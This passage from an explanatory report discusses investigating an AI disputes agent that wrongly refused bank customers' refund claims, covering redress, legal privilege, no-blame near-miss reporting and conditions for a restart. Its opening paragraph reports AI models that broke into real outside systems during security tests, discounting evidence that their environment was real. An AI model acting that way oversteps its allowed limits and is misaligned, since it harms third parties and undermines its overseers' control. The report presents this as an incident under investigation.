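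Investigators can still examine how the agent behaved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after its models broke into real outside systems during four security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Because a developer has a stake in the outcome when it assesses its own models, outside reviewers should be able to check the assessment against the records. People also made an error, since somebody had set up the tests with a live connection.

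For the disputes agent, investigators similarly need to check whether it had the device record showing the new phone before it proposed a refusal. If it did, the fault lies in how the model weighed the evidence. If the search had failed, engineers need to examine the tool.

### Compensating customers

The bank should pay each customer as soon as experts confirm that the refusal was wrongful, without waiting for a complaint. Refunding 510 customers, plus the 12 with missing records, costs £93,960 at £180 each. All of these payments are already late under the Regulations.

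Customers often lose more than the refund covers. Interest on £180 for three weeks comes to less than £1, but a customer may also have paid overdraft charges, missed a bill or spent hours on the phone. The Regulations cover the overdraft charges, and the Consumer Duty can require redress for other foreseeable harm. The letter should therefore ask about further losses and name someone who can pay compensation.

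It should also say plainly that the earlier refusal was wrong. If staff noted on a customer's account that she made a false claim, they have to correct the note and tell any other organisation that received it about the correction. Otherwise she may get her £180 back but lose her next dispute because of the same error.

### Privilege, candour and near misses

The bank's lawyers will probably want to run the investigation under legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. In England, it covers confidential legal advice, and documents made mainly for litigation that the client reasonably expects. The chief operating officer needs frank advice about whether the bank broke the law, which her lawyers can't give if every draft may end up in court.

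Legal privilege doesn't cover the decision records, the rota or the refusal figures, which existed before any lawyer became involved. It also doesn't excuse the bank from telling the FCA what happened. FCA rules require a firm to be open and cooperative, and a senior manager has a personal duty to disclose information the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The bank can have one team write a factual account for the regulator, engineers and board, and ask lawyers to advise separately on liability. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise was marked privileged on every page, but Cruise published it after a judge at the state commission directed the company to submit a copy.

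Fear of blame is harder to manage than legal privilege. Suppose a reviewer realises that he has approved 40 refusals without opening the files. If he expects to lose his job for saying so, he will keep quiet, and the bank will go on believing that its reviews work.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from US pilots and other aviation staff. It removes names before sharing the reports and has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. International rules also separate accident investigations, meant to prevent another accident, from proceedings to decide who was at fault.

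A near miss at the bank might be a batch of 14 wrongful refusals that a manager cancels during the two-hour hold, before any letter is sent. No customer loses money, but the same fault may later harm 510 customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, raised near misses in October (Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*). The FCA's general rules already apply to some near misses, because they cover serious matters that may occur in the foreseeable future. If the bank cancels the letters but doesn't fix the fault, it may therefore have to report the matter to the FCA.

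Executives could use no-blame reporting to protect themselves. The chief operating officer could report her own waiver and then claim immunity for it. Aviation has only partly solved this problem. European rules, for instance, withdraw protection for wilful misconduct and for serious disregard of an obvious risk. The bank can go further by protecting the act of reporting, but not what a leader does with the reports. The reviewer who admits to 40 unread files keeps his job. The chief operating officer is accountable if she reads his report and still leaves him with twice the work he can do properly.

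The FCA would find it difficult to copy aviation completely because it both collects firms' reports and punishes firms, so a bank that reports a near miss may be giving evidence against itself. An independent body could collect anonymous reports from many banks and publish the patterns. Banks would still have to notify the FCA of serious matters, as they do now. Banks that use the same provider might then hear about a faulty model before it refused their own customers.

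### Deciding whether to restart

A careful restart can still fail, as it did at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins in April 2026, when six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo said it had notified state and federal regulators "proactively", according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

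The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the motoring journalist Stephen Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited an imminent hazard to public safety and said the incidents had recurred despite the corrective action after May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

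Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including states where the California order doesn't apply (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, although it had no final fix for the closed-lane fault and could only keep them off freeways. Its city service continued, whereas Cruise had lost its entire driverless permit. Waymo's candour may have helped, but nobody was hurt in its incidents, so comparing the two cases doesn't show whether candour made the difference. Waymo also wasn't entirely candid when it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", since there had been 11 in under six weeks.

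The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The example bank should demand the same proof from its provider. If the provider supplies a new model, the bank should run the full test on fresh claims, not just rerun the 510 wrongly refused ones. If the provider restores the approved model instead, the earlier test results still count, provided the bank can confirm that it is the same model. The old version number is no longer enough to confirm this, so the bank should compare the agent's answers on settled claims with those it gave before the update.

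The chief operating officer will be under pressure to restart the agent, because the backlog grows every day and she approved the waiver that made the incident worse. Restarting should therefore also require the validator's agreement. The two of them might let the agent pay refunds again once the approved model is back and the nightly test is running, but have clerks decide every refusal until both reviewers return and the daily alarm has worked in a drill.
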